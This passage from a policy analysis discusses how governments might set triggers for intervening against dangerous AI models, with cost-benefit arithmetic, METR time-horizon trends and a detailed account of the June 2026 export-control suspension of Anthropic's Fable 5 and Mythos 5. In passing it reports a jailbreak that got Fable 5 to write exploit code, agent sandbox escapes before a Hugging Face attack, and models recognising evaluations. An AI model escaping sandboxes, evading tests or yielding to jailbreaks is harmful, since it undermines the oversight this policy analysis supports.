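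One of the institute's examples is a limit on how much models may improve within a given time, measured on tests they have not yet mastered. The institute stresses that its examples are not proposals, and it gives no numbers. A government that wanted to set such a limit today would have to start from what companies publish about themselves. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* argues that public benchmarks cannot show how much AI is speeding up AI development, and that the evidence has to come from inside companies.

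The best-known figure comes from Anthropic's R&D Automation Index, from September 2026. It puts the share of the company's AI R&D that Claude "leads", under human supervision, at less than 1% in February and 26% in August. Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings.

The index is hard to convert into research speed. If Claude did 26% of the work instantly and the rest took as long as before, research would go about 1.35 times as fast, and Claude would have to do half the work to double the pace. But Claude's share takes time, and Claude also helps with work that people lead. The institute points out that even full automation might only keep progress on its present course, because computing power could run short or each further discovery could take more effort. A threshold based on the index could therefore be crossed without any acceleration.

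In February 2026, Anthropic set its own threshold for AI R&D at a sustained doubling of the pace of progress, with AI compressing two years of progress at the 2018–2024 rate into one. In April, after readers asked what had to double, the company clarified that it meant the rate of progress in overall AI capabilities, not researchers' productivity. Anthropic had estimated that its staff were four times as productive with Mythos Preview, so if the threshold had measured productivity, the company would have been past it that spring by its own estimate.

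Earlier wordings had problems too. One version, preserved in ETO AGORA's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy*, set the threshold at fully automating the work of an entry-level, remote-only Anthropic researcher, or at a "dramatic acceleration" in the rate of scaling. On 10 February 2026, Anthropic judged that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed its threshold for automating research, but said it had become increasingly difficult to rule out that a model had done so, and that doing so depended on more subjective assessments than it would like. Two weeks later, it replaced the whole policy.

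Outsiders also can't tell from benchmark scores whether AI progress has sped up. According to the Institute for Progress, Anthropic's tests suggest that its Mythos models began a steeper trend, while Epoch AI's independent figures showed no recent speed-up as of August 2026. A trend also takes months to establish, and if the pace has doubled, AI will have advanced twice as far as usual by then. In the meantime, a company could keep people nominally in charge of more projects to stay below a threshold, or of fewer to impress investors.

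Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* commits the company to publishing risk reports with some redactions, but describes independent outside review as an aim. Until outsiders can check the index and the judgement about acceleration, both are better used as reasons to ask the company questions than as grounds for stopping its work.

### Incidents and expected harm

Incidents are the hardest kind of evidence to dismiss, but they usually come last. Either the victim or the developer may detect them, and near misses, such as the escapes before the Hugging Face attack, can provide earlier warning. Incident thresholds don't need to be redefined for each new model, since breaking into somebody's computer means the same thing whichever model does it. However, a threshold based on the number of incidents becomes less meaningful over time, because the number will rise as people use more agents,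 even if each agent becomes safer. A company can also keep its own count low by not looking for incidents.

The Institute for Progress gives another example, a threshold based on the total harm that misaligned models cause over some period rather than a simple count of incidents. This would give little weight to trivial incidents, but it would also delay action until the harm had added up.

In principle, governments care most about expected harm. California's SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The figures are a convention, and the earlier SB 1047 used mass casualties or $500 million in damage. Such figures should need little updating, apart from inflation, because they don't depend on how developers build AI.

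The probability is hard to estimate, and SB 53 leaves the estimate to the developer. Suppose two experts agree about what a model can do, but one puts the chance of a $1 billion incident at 1 in 10,000 and the other at 1 in 100. The expected loss is $100,000 for the first and $10 million for the second. There have been too few catastrophes to show which is right. A developer that wants a low figure can also assume that its safeguards will work. The definition in SB 53 determines which risks developers must assess and report, but the law sets no probability at which officials must step in.

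### International red lines

Some scientists and politicians want governments to agree on a few red lines, things that no AI system may do or be able to do, wherever it is built. Chinese and Western researchers who met in Beijing in March 2024 proposed five. These rule out AI that copies or improves itself without explicit human approval and assistance, seeks undue power, substantially helps someone to design weapons of mass destruction, carries out seriously damaging cyberattacks on its own, or consistently misleads its makers or regulators about any of this. In September 2025, the Global Call for AI Red Lines asked governments to reach an international agreement on red lines by the end of 2026.

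Agreeing on the wording of such red lines is easier than agreeing on how to test for violations. Claude now leads about a quarter of Anthropic's AI research under supervision. Whether the ban on self-improvement without human approval allows this depends on whether people have to approve each experiment, each training run or only the research plan for the year. For the cyberattack line, governments would have to decide whether success in a simulated network counts, how many successes in a hundred attempts are too many, and whether to test the model with its safeguards on. Astra's result in the UK AISI simulation could be a violation or irrelevant, depending on those choices.

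More concrete thresholds have other drawbacks. The Institute for Progress gives the example of an AI system that develops an efficient way to break a major encryption standard such as RSA or AES. Outsiders could easily verify this by encrypting a message and checking whether the system recovered it. But a model could do enormous damage by exploiting ordinary software flaws long before it could break AES. Another of the institute's examples is a system that designs and makes an effective biological weapon for less than a set amount, using equipment anyone can buy. No tester could safely demonstrate that, so governments would have to rely on partial exercises and argue about what those exercises prove. Governments would also be reluctant to show their best biological and cyber tests to the rivals who would have to accept the results.

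### GPT-6 Astra in August and September 2026

On the evening of 6 August, OpenAI concluded that it could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities in Astra, and it said so publicly the next day. It paused internal Astra work that did not yet meet stricter security requirements and extended its monitoring to every use of Astra as an agent. On 18 August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) disclosed a two-week pause in reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) on its latest models intended for release. OpenAI's largest planned run of this kind was still on hold at that point and restarted on 28 August. On 1 September, OpenAI declared that Astra was Critical and that its safeguards were good enough for release. The rollout began two days later.

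| Threshold | When Astra or OpenAI would have crossed it | Days before rollout |
|---|---|---|
| Company spending above $1 billion a year | Almost certainly before work on Astra began | Not tied to Astra |
| Training compute above 10^25 or 10^26 FLOP | During training, if the run was that large; OpenAI's statements give no figure | Unknown |
| Incident involving the company's models | 20 July, when OpenAI linked its agents to the Hugging Face attack | 45 |
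| Incident involving Astra | Not crossed; Astra took no part in that attack | None |
| Capability that the developer cannot rule out | 7 August | 27 |
| Capability that the developer has confirmed | 1 September | 2 |
| Pace of automated research | Unknown; OpenAI's statements on Astra give no figure | Unknown |
| Expected harm | Not crossed, if OpenAI was right about its safeguards | None |

Spending and compute thresholds could have required OpenAI to test Astra and report the results. They would have done little to help officials see that this model was different, since OpenAI's earlier models had probably crossed them too. The capability threshold did distinguish Astra, but the date Astra crossed it depends on the standard of proof. A government that acted when OpenAI could not rule out the danger would have had 27 days, 25 more than one that waited for confirmation. Even 27 days is less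 than the 30 that Executive Order 14409 allows for government access, and on 7 August OpenAI was still saying that it would arrange testing by government agencies.

Astra also provides some support for Ball and Ramakrishnan. An incident threshold for individual models would not have applied to Astra, because other models attacked Hugging Face. Yet OpenAI paused some of Astra's training after that attack, because the weaknesses were in research systems and monitoring shared across OpenAI's models. A threshold for the company as a whole would have been crossed 18 days before the first public warning about Astra's own abilities.

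Officials would have had the least information about expected harm. In OpenAI's tests with jailbreaks, Astra refused 91.5% of forbidden cyber requests, compared with 59% for Sol. About one in twelve requests therefore got past Astra's refusals and could be stopped only by OpenAI's other filters. OpenAI judged the remaining risk acceptable but did not publish an estimate of it. The company also restricted the most advanced cyber functions to a small group of testers. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports OpenAI's warning that the safeguards might interrupt legitimate work, including work unrelated to cybersecurity.

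OpenAI decided both that Astra had crossed the threshold and that its own response was sufficient. The first decision involved a good deal of judgement. OpenAI's definition requires exploits in "many" hardened systems, while the examples it published were attacks on a browser and an operating system, plus two previously unknown flaws that Astra found during a benchmark. OpenAI chose the cautious reading, but a company under more commercial pressure could have decided from the same results that two or three systems were not "many" and released the model under the lower High rating.

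## How early and how sensitively to set a trigger

When OpenAI paused some of its work on Astra before confirming that the model was Critical, it risked delaying a harmless model. Waiting for confirmation would have meant working under weaker security on a model that might be dangerous. A government that sets a trigger faces the same trade-off between false alarms and misses, and where it should set the trigger depends on how much harm each would do.

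### The cost rule

Suppose that intervening would prevent the harm, and that officials put the probability that a model is dangerous at *p*. Call the cost of a false alarm *C* and the cost of a miss *L*. If the government intervenes, its expected loss is (1 − *p*) × *C*, because intervening is a mistake only if the model is safe. If it stays out, its expected loss is *p* × *L*. Intervening is therefore better when *pL* is greater than (1 − *p*)*C*, which rearranges to:

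*p* > *C*/(*C* + *L*)

The costs and error rates in this and all later examples are illustrative. Say a miss would cost $100 billion. If a false alarm costs $2 billion, perhaps because the government only delays a release by a few weeks, the line is 2/102, or about 2%. If it costs $50 billion, because the government shuts down a developer's main product for a year, the line is 50/150, or about 33%. The same evidence could justify the delay but not the shutdown.

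The rule counts an intervention's cost only when the alarm is false. If customers lose $50 billion worth of useful service whether or not the danger is real, the line becomes *C*/*L*, which is 50% for the shutdown and still 2% for the delay. Interventions can also fail. If they prevent the harm only half the time, the original line rises from 2% to about 4% for the delay and from 33% to 50% for the shutdown. Both complications make an expensive intervention considerably harder to justify but matter little for a cheap one.

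### What a positive test is worth

Officials can use Bayes' rule to convert a test result into the probability that a model is dangerous. The rule combines how common dangerous models are with how often the test is wrong. Suppose that 1% of models are dangerous, and that a test flags 80% of the dangerous ones and 5% of the safe ones. Out of 10,000 models, the test flags 80 of the 100 dangerous ones and 495 of the 9,900 safe ones. Only 80 of the 575 flagged models, or about 14%, are dangerous.

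That is well above 2% and well below 33%, so the government should delay a flagged model but not shut the product down. For each flagged model, the expected cost is $1.7 billion for a needless delay, $13.9 billion for ignoring the flag, and $43 billion for a needless shutdown.

The delay also gives officials time to run a second test. If that test is as accurate as the first and its errors are independent, a second flag raises the probability of danger to 72%, enough to justify the shutdown. A pass lowers it to about 3%, still just enough to justify the delay. A mild, reversible first step therefore allows a much earlier trigger than a drastic one.

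Independence between tests is a strong assumption, because a model that recognises one test may well recognise the next. Zvi Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* quotes OpenAI's finding that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of knowing it was being evaluated than GPT-6 Astra had. If such awareness cut the test's detection rate from 80% to 40%, a model that passed would be three times as likely to be dangerous, with the chance rising from 0.2% to 0.6%.

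Testers can usually catch more dangerous models by lowering the score at which they flag one, but this also causes more false alarms. Suppose a lower cutoff catches 95% of dangerous models but flags 20% of safe ones. Among 10,000 models, it would catch 15 more dangerous ones, avoiding $1.5 trillion in losses, but cause 1,485 more false alarms. The lower cutoff is worth using only if each false alarm costs less than about $1 billion. It is therefore worth using if a flag leads to a requirement to run a few million dollars' worth of further tests, but not if it leads to the $2 billion delay.

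### Lead time

An accurate trigger is no use if the government can't respond in time. Suppose the measured capability doubles every *T* months, and officials need *D* months to notice, decide and act. In that time, the capability grows by a factor of 2^(*D*/*T*). To finish by the time it reaches the dangerous level, officials must set the trigger no higher than 2^(−*D*/*T*) of that level. If *T* is 4 and *D* is 12, the capability doubles three times while they respond, so the trigger must be no higher than one eighth of the dangerous level.

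| Doubling time | Trigger if the response takes 3 months | 6 months | 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 months | 35% of the dangerous level | 12.5% | 1.6% |
| 3.6 months | 56% | 31% | 10% |
| 4 months | 59% | 35% | 12.5% |
| 7 months | 74% | 55% | 30% |

A government that responds faster can set a later trigger, and will probably have fewer false alarms as a result. Measurement takes up some of the response time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that one of its standard evaluations takes at least one to two weeks. Deeper investigations take much longer. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR studied how fast Anthropic's models were improving, working at the company from 12 August to 29 October 2026, and published its report on 5 November. A capability that doubles every 3.6 months would have grown by about 70% between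 the start of that investigation and the report.

The doubling times in the table come mostly from METR's "time horizon". A model's time horizon is how long a human expert takes to do tasks that the model is expected to complete half the time. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) found that it had doubled about every seven months since 2019. METR updated its measurements in November 2026 and now puts the doubling time at about 3.6 months, according to *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026). Recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can complete tasks that take a person about a working week.

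Suppose a government decided that a model would be dangerous once it could do eight weeks' work, or 320 hours. If the government needed a year to respond and capability doubled every four months, it would have to set the trigger at 40 hours, which is about Astra's level. If capability doubled every 3.6 months, the trigger would be 32 hours, and Astra would already have passed it. Officials would then have to act on a model that could do only about an eighth of the work they had defined as dangerous.

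Before November, they couldn't have measured such a trigger reliably. METR had warned since May that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with the tasks it then had. Under the one-eighth rule, the trigger is 16 hours when the dangerous level is 128 hours, or a little over three working weeks, so the trigger for any higher dangerous level would have been in the unreliable range.

Measurements near the top of the reliable range were also uncertain. METR (2026) had timed people on only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and used estimates for the rest. In March 2026, METR (2026) said that correcting a modelling mistake had lowered recent models' time horizons by up to 20%. If capability doubles every four months, a 20% error moves the date of a trigger by a little over a month, and a twofold error moves it by four months.

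### Is growth steady enough?

The lead-time formula assumes a constant doubling time. METR found that steady exponential growth fit the time horizons of models released up to March 2025 much better than a straight line or a curve that reaches infinity at a fixed date. *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI quickly takes over AI research, argues that time horizons are growing faster than exponentially. *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* describes this claim as not very well supported on METR's measure, but better supported on an alternative that compares models' reliability with humans'.

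METR's investigation of Anthropic is the best evidence so far of a recent change in the pace of progress. On Anthropic's own index of test results, its models improved 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. The index is not measured in hours, so this doesn't mean that the time horizon now doubles twice as fast. If the doubling time *T* did fall from four months to two, the trigger for a 12-month response would drop from one eighth of the dangerous level to one sixty-fourth.

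METR attributed about 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI in research, although it called that number very uncertain. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of it. METR was confident that faster growth in compute was not the cause. The cause matters for setting a trigger because a speed-up from spending should fade when budgets stop growing, while one from AI doing research may reinforce itself. Outsiders can't settle the question because Anthropic redacted the most important evidence, according to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026).

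Naam also argues that benchmarks exaggerate what AI can do in real research. He estimates that agents succeed 80% of the time on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google. Extrapolating from benchmarks gives task lengths 33 times as long for OpenAI and 41 times as long for Google. If this gap were constant, officials could correct for it by defining the dangerous level on the benchmark's scale, but Naam finds that it is widening. A benchmark trigger could therefore fire too early for dangers that depend on AI doing research. It might still be about right for hacking, where success is as easy to check as in a benchmark.

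AI agents have also improved at real work. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* reports that OpenAI's agents completed 35% of its four-to-eight-hour research tasks without human intervention in October 2026, up from 13% in March. Models still struggle with judgement. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

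The idea of "one eighth of the dangerous level" is also flawed because, as Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability*, AI capability has no good scale on which each extra unit always means the same improvement. A model with a 40-hour time horizon is not one eighth as dangerous as a model with a 320-hour one. Officials can partly avoid this problem by asking forecasters which test result is likely to come a year before the danger and setting the trigger there. This won't work if a dangerous ability appears with no weaker version beforehand.

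### When it pays to wait

The cost rule assumes that a government must act now or never, but often it can wait for better evidence. The economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher showed in 1974 that when a decision is irreversible and more information is coming, keeping the choice open is itself valuable. They were writing about the environment, where preserving a wild valley leaves the option of developing it later, but developing it can't be undone. In *Investment under Uncertainty* (1994), Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck applied similar reasoning to companies. A firm that could not recover the cost of a new factory should often wait to build it, even if the factory looks profitable today.

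Suppose the flagged model has a 14% chance of being dangerous, and a conclusive test would take three months. Shutting the product down now has an expected cost of $43 billion. If the government waits, and shuts it down only if the test confirms the danger, it loses only if the harm happens within those three months. If a dangerous model has a 10% chance of causing the harm in that time, the expected loss from waiting is $1.4 billion, so the government should wait for the test result before ordering a shutdown.

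The answer is less clear for the $2 billion delay. If the government imposes it now, the expected cost is $1.7 billion. Waiting is better only if a dangerous model has less than about a 12% chance of causing the harm within three months.

This reasoning favours early intervention when waiting could lead to something irreversible. If the developer publishes the model's weights during those three months, the test result will come too late, because nobody can recall the copies. Delaying the release keeps the choice open, as leaving the valley undeveloped does in Arrow and Fisher's example. Barnett considers the development or release of a catastrophically dangerous model almost impossible to reverse. He recommends acting early to preserve the power to restrain AI, because there are no clear "points of no return" by which a government could tell that it had waited too long.

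His argument is strongest for measures that do little harm. A year-long shutdown could also do permanent damage, for example if the developer's staff left and its investors withdrew. When both choices are partly irreversible, officials can't tell which is better from option value alone and have to compare the permanent losses from each.

### One trigger or several

Interventions differ in cost, so each should have its own trigger. With the same $100 billion loss, a $10 million programme of extra tests is worth ordering once the probability of that loss reaches 0.01%, the delay once it reaches 2%, and the shutdown once it reaches 33%. A government that used a single trigger for all three would order the tests far too late or the shutdown far too early.

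*The Last Vote* (2025) proposes a graduated scheme. Enhanced monitoring starts when there is at least a 10% chance that a risk score is 0.2 or more, a regulatory review at a 5% chance of 0.5 or more, and an emergency response at a 1% chance of 0.8 or more. Applying the cost rule in reverse shows how much worse than a false alarm a miss would have to be to justify each threshold. Acting at 10% makes sense if a miss would be nine times as bad, and acting at 1% if it would be 99 times as bad. The scheme later raises the emergency threshold to 5%, which lowers the ratio to 19. People who can't agree on a dollar value for a catastrophe may find these ratios easier to debate.

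Hastings-Woodhouse recommends that a government-run AGI project leave a significant buffer between the capabilities that staff must report and those that trigger a pause. If capability doubled every four months, with the reporting threshold at one eighth of the dangerous level and the pause threshold at one half, officials would have eight months between the two thresholds to investigate and another four to make the pause effective. If capability doubled every two months, they would have four months and then two. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) recommends a graduated response to AI's effects on jobs, but acknowledges that this assumes the disruption will take years. If capabilities grow quickly enough, a government that insists on going through every step may reach the last one too late.

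Graduated schemes can also start too late. *Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response* (2026) finds that current frameworks miss dangers when they require confirmed harm or assess each incident separately. The sandbox escapes that preceded the Hugging Face attack would not have triggered a scheme that required confirmed harm.

### Automatic triggers and official judgement

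An automatic trigger takes effect as soon as a measurement crosses the line. This shortens the response time and leaves less opportunity for lobbying. If the doubling time were four months and automation cut *D* from 12 months to four, the trigger could move from one eighth of the dangerous level to one half. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that automated limits can act on a warning before anyone understands the underlying problem.

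Parties that agree on a trigger in advance may still disagree about whether a model or company has crossed it. *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (2026) warns that such disputes can block action, and recommends that states verify and enforce developers' commitments.

Anthropic's threshold for AI research, a sustained doubling of the pace of progress, has already led to a dispute over whether it has been crossed. METR's central estimate of the speedup at Anthropic was 1.9, with a confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. An automatic trigger at two would not fire if the law used the central estimate, but would fire if it used the top of the interval. METR also compared recent progress with the period from March 2024 to October 2025, while Anthropic's threshold refers to the pace from 2018 to 2024. Ajeya Cotra of METR wrote that the threshold appeared to have been crossed already,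 as Mowshowitz reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, agreed with many of METR's conclusions but said it was hard to tell exactly how much AI was speeding up the company's research.

Automatic triggers can also act on bad measurements. Suppose a law blocked the release of any model with a time horizon above 14 hours. A correction as large as METR's could lower a 15-hour result to 12 hours after the law had stopped the release. Officials with discretion might notice that a result looked wrong before acting, but they might also use doubts about the measurement as an excuse to do nothing.

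It makes sense to automate cheap, temporary steps and leave expensive ones to officials. For example, a high test score could automatically trigger a 30-day hold on a release, while a shutdown would need a minister's decision. The law would also have to specify what happens if officials have not decided by day 30. If the hold lapses, delays will cause misses, and if it continues, they will cause false alarms. Under the cost rule, the hold should continue if the probability of danger is still above the threshold for another 30-day hold.

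### Costs and probabilities that nobody knows

Nobody knows what share of frontier models is dangerous. If the share were 0.1% instead of 1%, a flagged model would have a 1.6% chance of being dangerous, too low to justify even the $2 billion delay. If it were 5%, the chance would be 46%, high enough to justify the shutdown. The test's detection rate is also hard to measure, because testers would need a set of models they already knew were dangerous.

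The cost of a miss is even harder to estimate, and a very large figure can make the test irrelevant. Suppose a miss would cost $100 trillion, roughly a year of the world's economic output. The $50 billion shutdown would then be justified whenever the chance that a model is dangerous exceeded 0.05%. A model that passes the test still has a 0.2% chance of being dangerous, so the government would shut it down too. Anyone who thinks a miss would cost this much should ask for much better tests, or for limits that don't depend on testing each model.

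Officials can often decide without a precise estimate of the loss from a miss. For a model with a 14% chance of being dangerous, the delay is worthwhile if a miss would cost more than about $12 billion, and the shutdown if it would cost more than about $309 billion. Two officials who put the loss at $50 billion and $200 billion should both support the delay and reject the shutdown. If one of them instead put the loss at $5 billion, they would disagree about the delay. They could then consider a cheaper measure, such as limiting the release to a few thousand users for a month. If that costs $500 million, it is worthwhile for any loss above about $3 billion, so both officials can support it.

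## Powers governments have used and powers proposed

The cost rule compares delays and shutdowns on the assumption that a government can order them. Congress has never passed a law specifically for stopping a dangerous AI model, so US officials have to look for that power in laws written for other purposes. In June 2026, the Commerce Department used export controls to force two of Anthropic's newest models offline worldwide. Two weeks later, OpenAI limited the release of its new model at the government's request.

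### The order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. The two share one underlying model, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was open to the public. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was available only to a small group of partners in Project Glasswing, Anthropic's defensive cybersecurity programme. The government had helped test Fable 5 and approved its release, according to a person close to the company cited in a Reuters report (The Straits Times, *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*, 2026).

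Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick at 5:21 pm Eastern time on Friday 12 June. Anthropic would need a licence to export or transfer either model to any destination or any "foreign person", and Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties, according to The Straits Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models*. In export law, a foreign person is roughly anyone who is neither a US citizen nor a lawful permanent resident. The order therefore covered transfers to a Canadian engineer in Anthropic's offices as well as to a customer in Berlin.

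Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for every customer. Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026) says the company had about 90 minutes to comply, while Anthropic says the order took effect immediately. (Spencer Fane is a law firm that represented a customer suing over the order.)

Accounts of how long the episode lasted vary, but Anthropic's announcements settle the dates. Lutnick spoke of "the past two weeks", while S&P Global (2026) gives roughly two and a half weeks. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) says Lutnick's second letter came one week after the first, although the dates it gives are two weeks apart.

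| Date | What happened | Days since the order |
|---|---|---|
| 9 June | Anthropic released both models | 3 days before |
| 12 June | Commerce issued the order and Anthropic suspended both models | 0 |
| 26 June | Commerce allowed listed organisations to use Mythos 5 | 14 |
| 30 June | Commerce lifted the controls on both models | 18 |
| 1 July | Anthropic began restoring Fable 5 worldwide | 19 |

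The controls lasted 18 days. Fable 5 was unavailable to the public for about 19 days, after being available for only three.

### Why Commerce acted

The letter gave a reason but apparently no evidence. According to Reuters, it cited a risk that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern would use the models. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* notes that the letter did not explain which military intelligence uses the models would enable. Anthropic said the same day, in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), that it had received only verbal evidence of a possible jailbreak.

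That jailbreak came from researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power. They got Fable 5 to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) summarises the government's side, as given by David Sacks, formerly the White House's AI adviser. Sacks said the administration had asked Anthropic to fix the flaw or withdraw the model, and that Anthropic had refused. He described the jailbreak as enabling the "operability of a cyber weapon".

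Anthropic called it narrow. In the company's own tests, Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 all found the same vulnerabilities, and every other model tested could reproduce the exploit, including the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. If these results are right, suspending Fable 5 kept almost nothing from a foreign intelligence service, which could have used Kimi instead. Anthropic had a great deal of money at stake, but more than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts, including leaders at Nvidia and Adobe, signed an open letter supporting its position.

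Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Commerce Department's export control office, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), defended the order before a House committee in July. He would neither confirm nor deny a report that Amazon's chief executive had raised the matter with the White House, but said the order "wasn't based on a phone call". According to S&P Global, he said it rested on the department's own evaluation of the risk and pointed to CAISI as the office that does such assessments. Anthropic says CAISI's researchers tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. It is hard to see how CAISI's assessment supported a worldwide suspension, unless CAISI reached that view only after the order or was more worried about the underlying model than about its safeguards.

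The order also didn't fit the danger very well. Officials were worried about what a jailbroken model could do, but the letter restricted access by nationality. If Anthropic had been able to separate its users that way, an American criminal could have used Fable 5 without a licence, while a foreign employee working on the safeguards could not. Anthropic's American staff could still use the models internally. Requiring Anthropic to block the technique or send cybersecurity requests to an older model, both of which it eventually did, would have addressed the reported flaw with much less disruption.

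### The terms of the settlement

Anthropic's technical staff met officials almost daily, and Commerce relaxed the order in two stages. It first restored some access to Mythos 5, the less protected model. Lutnick's letter of 26 June, quoted in Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), allowed the organisations on an attached list to use Mythos 5, along with their foreign employees and Anthropic's own. Mythos 5 was protected mainly by limiting who could use it, but Fable 5 was for everyone, so it depended on its filters. Commerce kept Fable 5 restricted until Anthropic had improved them.

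Anthropic trained a new classifier that it says blocks the technique in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time. The classifier also flags harmless requests more often during ordinary coding and debugging, so the episode still inconveniences Fable 5's users, even if the jailbreak was as minor as Anthropic says.

According to Spencer Fane, a law firm with a client in the dispute, the letter that lifted the controls on 30 June lists three commitments by Anthropic: to look for and address security risks, to help the government develop release protocols and standards for the company's present and later models, and to report malicious activity. Commerce reserved the right to restore the licence requirement if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments. LB.ua's *США скасували обмеження щодо доступу для іноземців до найпотужніших ШІ-моделей компанії Anthropic* (2026), a Ukrainian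 article based on Reuters, reports much the same terms. Spencer Fane found no criteria in the letter for restoring the controls and no right to notice, a hearing or an appeal.

Anthropic announced four broader commitments the same day. It promised government partners earlier access to models that materially advance capabilities relevant to national security, quick notice of significant jailbreaks, staff and compute for joint research, and help with a voluntary industry standard. The company says these combine existing work with new proposals, so they may not all be concessions to Commerce. They could still change what officials can see, because early access gives testers the safeguards as well as the model and lets them work alongside Anthropic's engineers.

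The dispute also showed that there was no agreed way to judge how serious a jailbreak is. Anthropic is drafting one with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. It would score a jailbreak on how far it takes the user beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it enables, how little effort it needs, and how easily someone could discover it. Amazon's jailbreak would probably score low on the first two, if Anthropic's tests were right. It might score high on the other two, because Anthropic described the technique as essentially asking the model to read a codebase and fix its flaws. The overall rating would depend on how the scale weights the four criteria, which Anthropic has not yet said. Even if officials and Anthropic agreed on the scores, they could still disagree about whether to suspend the model.

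### Was the order legal?

Commerce used an "is informed" letter, a private notice that a company now needs a licence for a particular export. It takes effect without public rulemaking. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026) explains that Commerce has used such letters fairly regularly to stop sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular customers in China. A letter covering every foreign national in the world was unprecedented.

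Mayer Brown identifies two legal grounds in the letter. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. A section of the export regulations lets BIS require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military-intelligence users in certain countries. Lawyers have questioned whether either provision covers what Commerce did.

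An AI model may not count as controlled "technology". The law defines technology as information necessary to develop, produce or use an item, and the letter did not identify one. The Biden administration had written a rule that explicitly covered model weights, but Commerce announced in May 2025 that it would rescind the rule.

A bigger doubt is whether using a model over the internet is an export. A customer types a request and gets an answer, while the weights stay on Anthropic's servers. BIS published advisory opinions in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that treated remote use of cloud software as outside export controls, and companies have relied on them since. In January 2026, the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act, a bill that would extend the controls to remote access. The House would have had little need for the bill if Commerce already had this power.

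Commerce could answer that access lets foreigners copy a model through distillation, which means training another model on its answers to a huge number of questions. Anthropic itself has accused Chinese companies of doing this. The Harvard Law Review essay makes a comparison with ordinary software that counts against this argument. Programmers can sometimes reconstruct a program's source code from the version that a computer runs, but the regulations do not treat showing that version to a foreigner in the United States as an export. If the possibility of slow, imperfect copying doesn't make that an export, it is unclear why it should make access to a model one.

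Rozenshtein, who considered the order at least legally plausible, suggests another argument, that a model's answer could itself be controlled technology if it gave someone the information needed to build a cyberweapon. That would justify blocking such answers. To justify cutting off all foreigners, including those with harmless requests such as help with a spreadsheet, Commerce would have to show that Anthropic's filters couldn't reliably separate dangerous answers from harmless ones.

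The order also claimed worldwide reach under a provision tied to specific countries, and Commerce may have skipped a required procedure. On 18 June, four members of Congress, two from each party, wrote to ask Lutnick whether he had followed the interagency and public notice process that the 2018 Act requires for emerging technologies (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations*, 2026). Kessler later said that "is informed" letters do not need formal approval from the State, Defense and Energy departments. That describes how BIS normally handles such letters but doesn't settle whether the Act required more when Commerce relied on its power over emerging technology.

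The order's legal support is strongest for its limits on direct access to the weights, since such access is probably a transfer of technology. A control on the weights alone would have affected some of Anthropic's foreign staff and hardly any customers. The part of the order that took the models away from the public has the weakest legal support.

No court has ruled on any of this. Legion LegalTech, a customer with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June, arguing that Commerce had exceeded its authority. It dropped the case after access returned, according to Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026). A suspension of a few weeks can end before a court rules. Later challenges will also be difficult, because the 2018 Act exempts export control decisions from the ordinary rules on judicial review of agencies. Challengers would have to argue that Commerce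 went beyond the statute or violated the Constitution.

### The limited release of GPT-5.6

On 26 June, the day Commerce partly restored Mythos 5, OpenAI announced its GPT-5.6 models but did not release them to the public. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) says the company had shown the government its plans and the models' capabilities beforehand. At the government's request, it first gave access to a small group of partners and told officials who they were.

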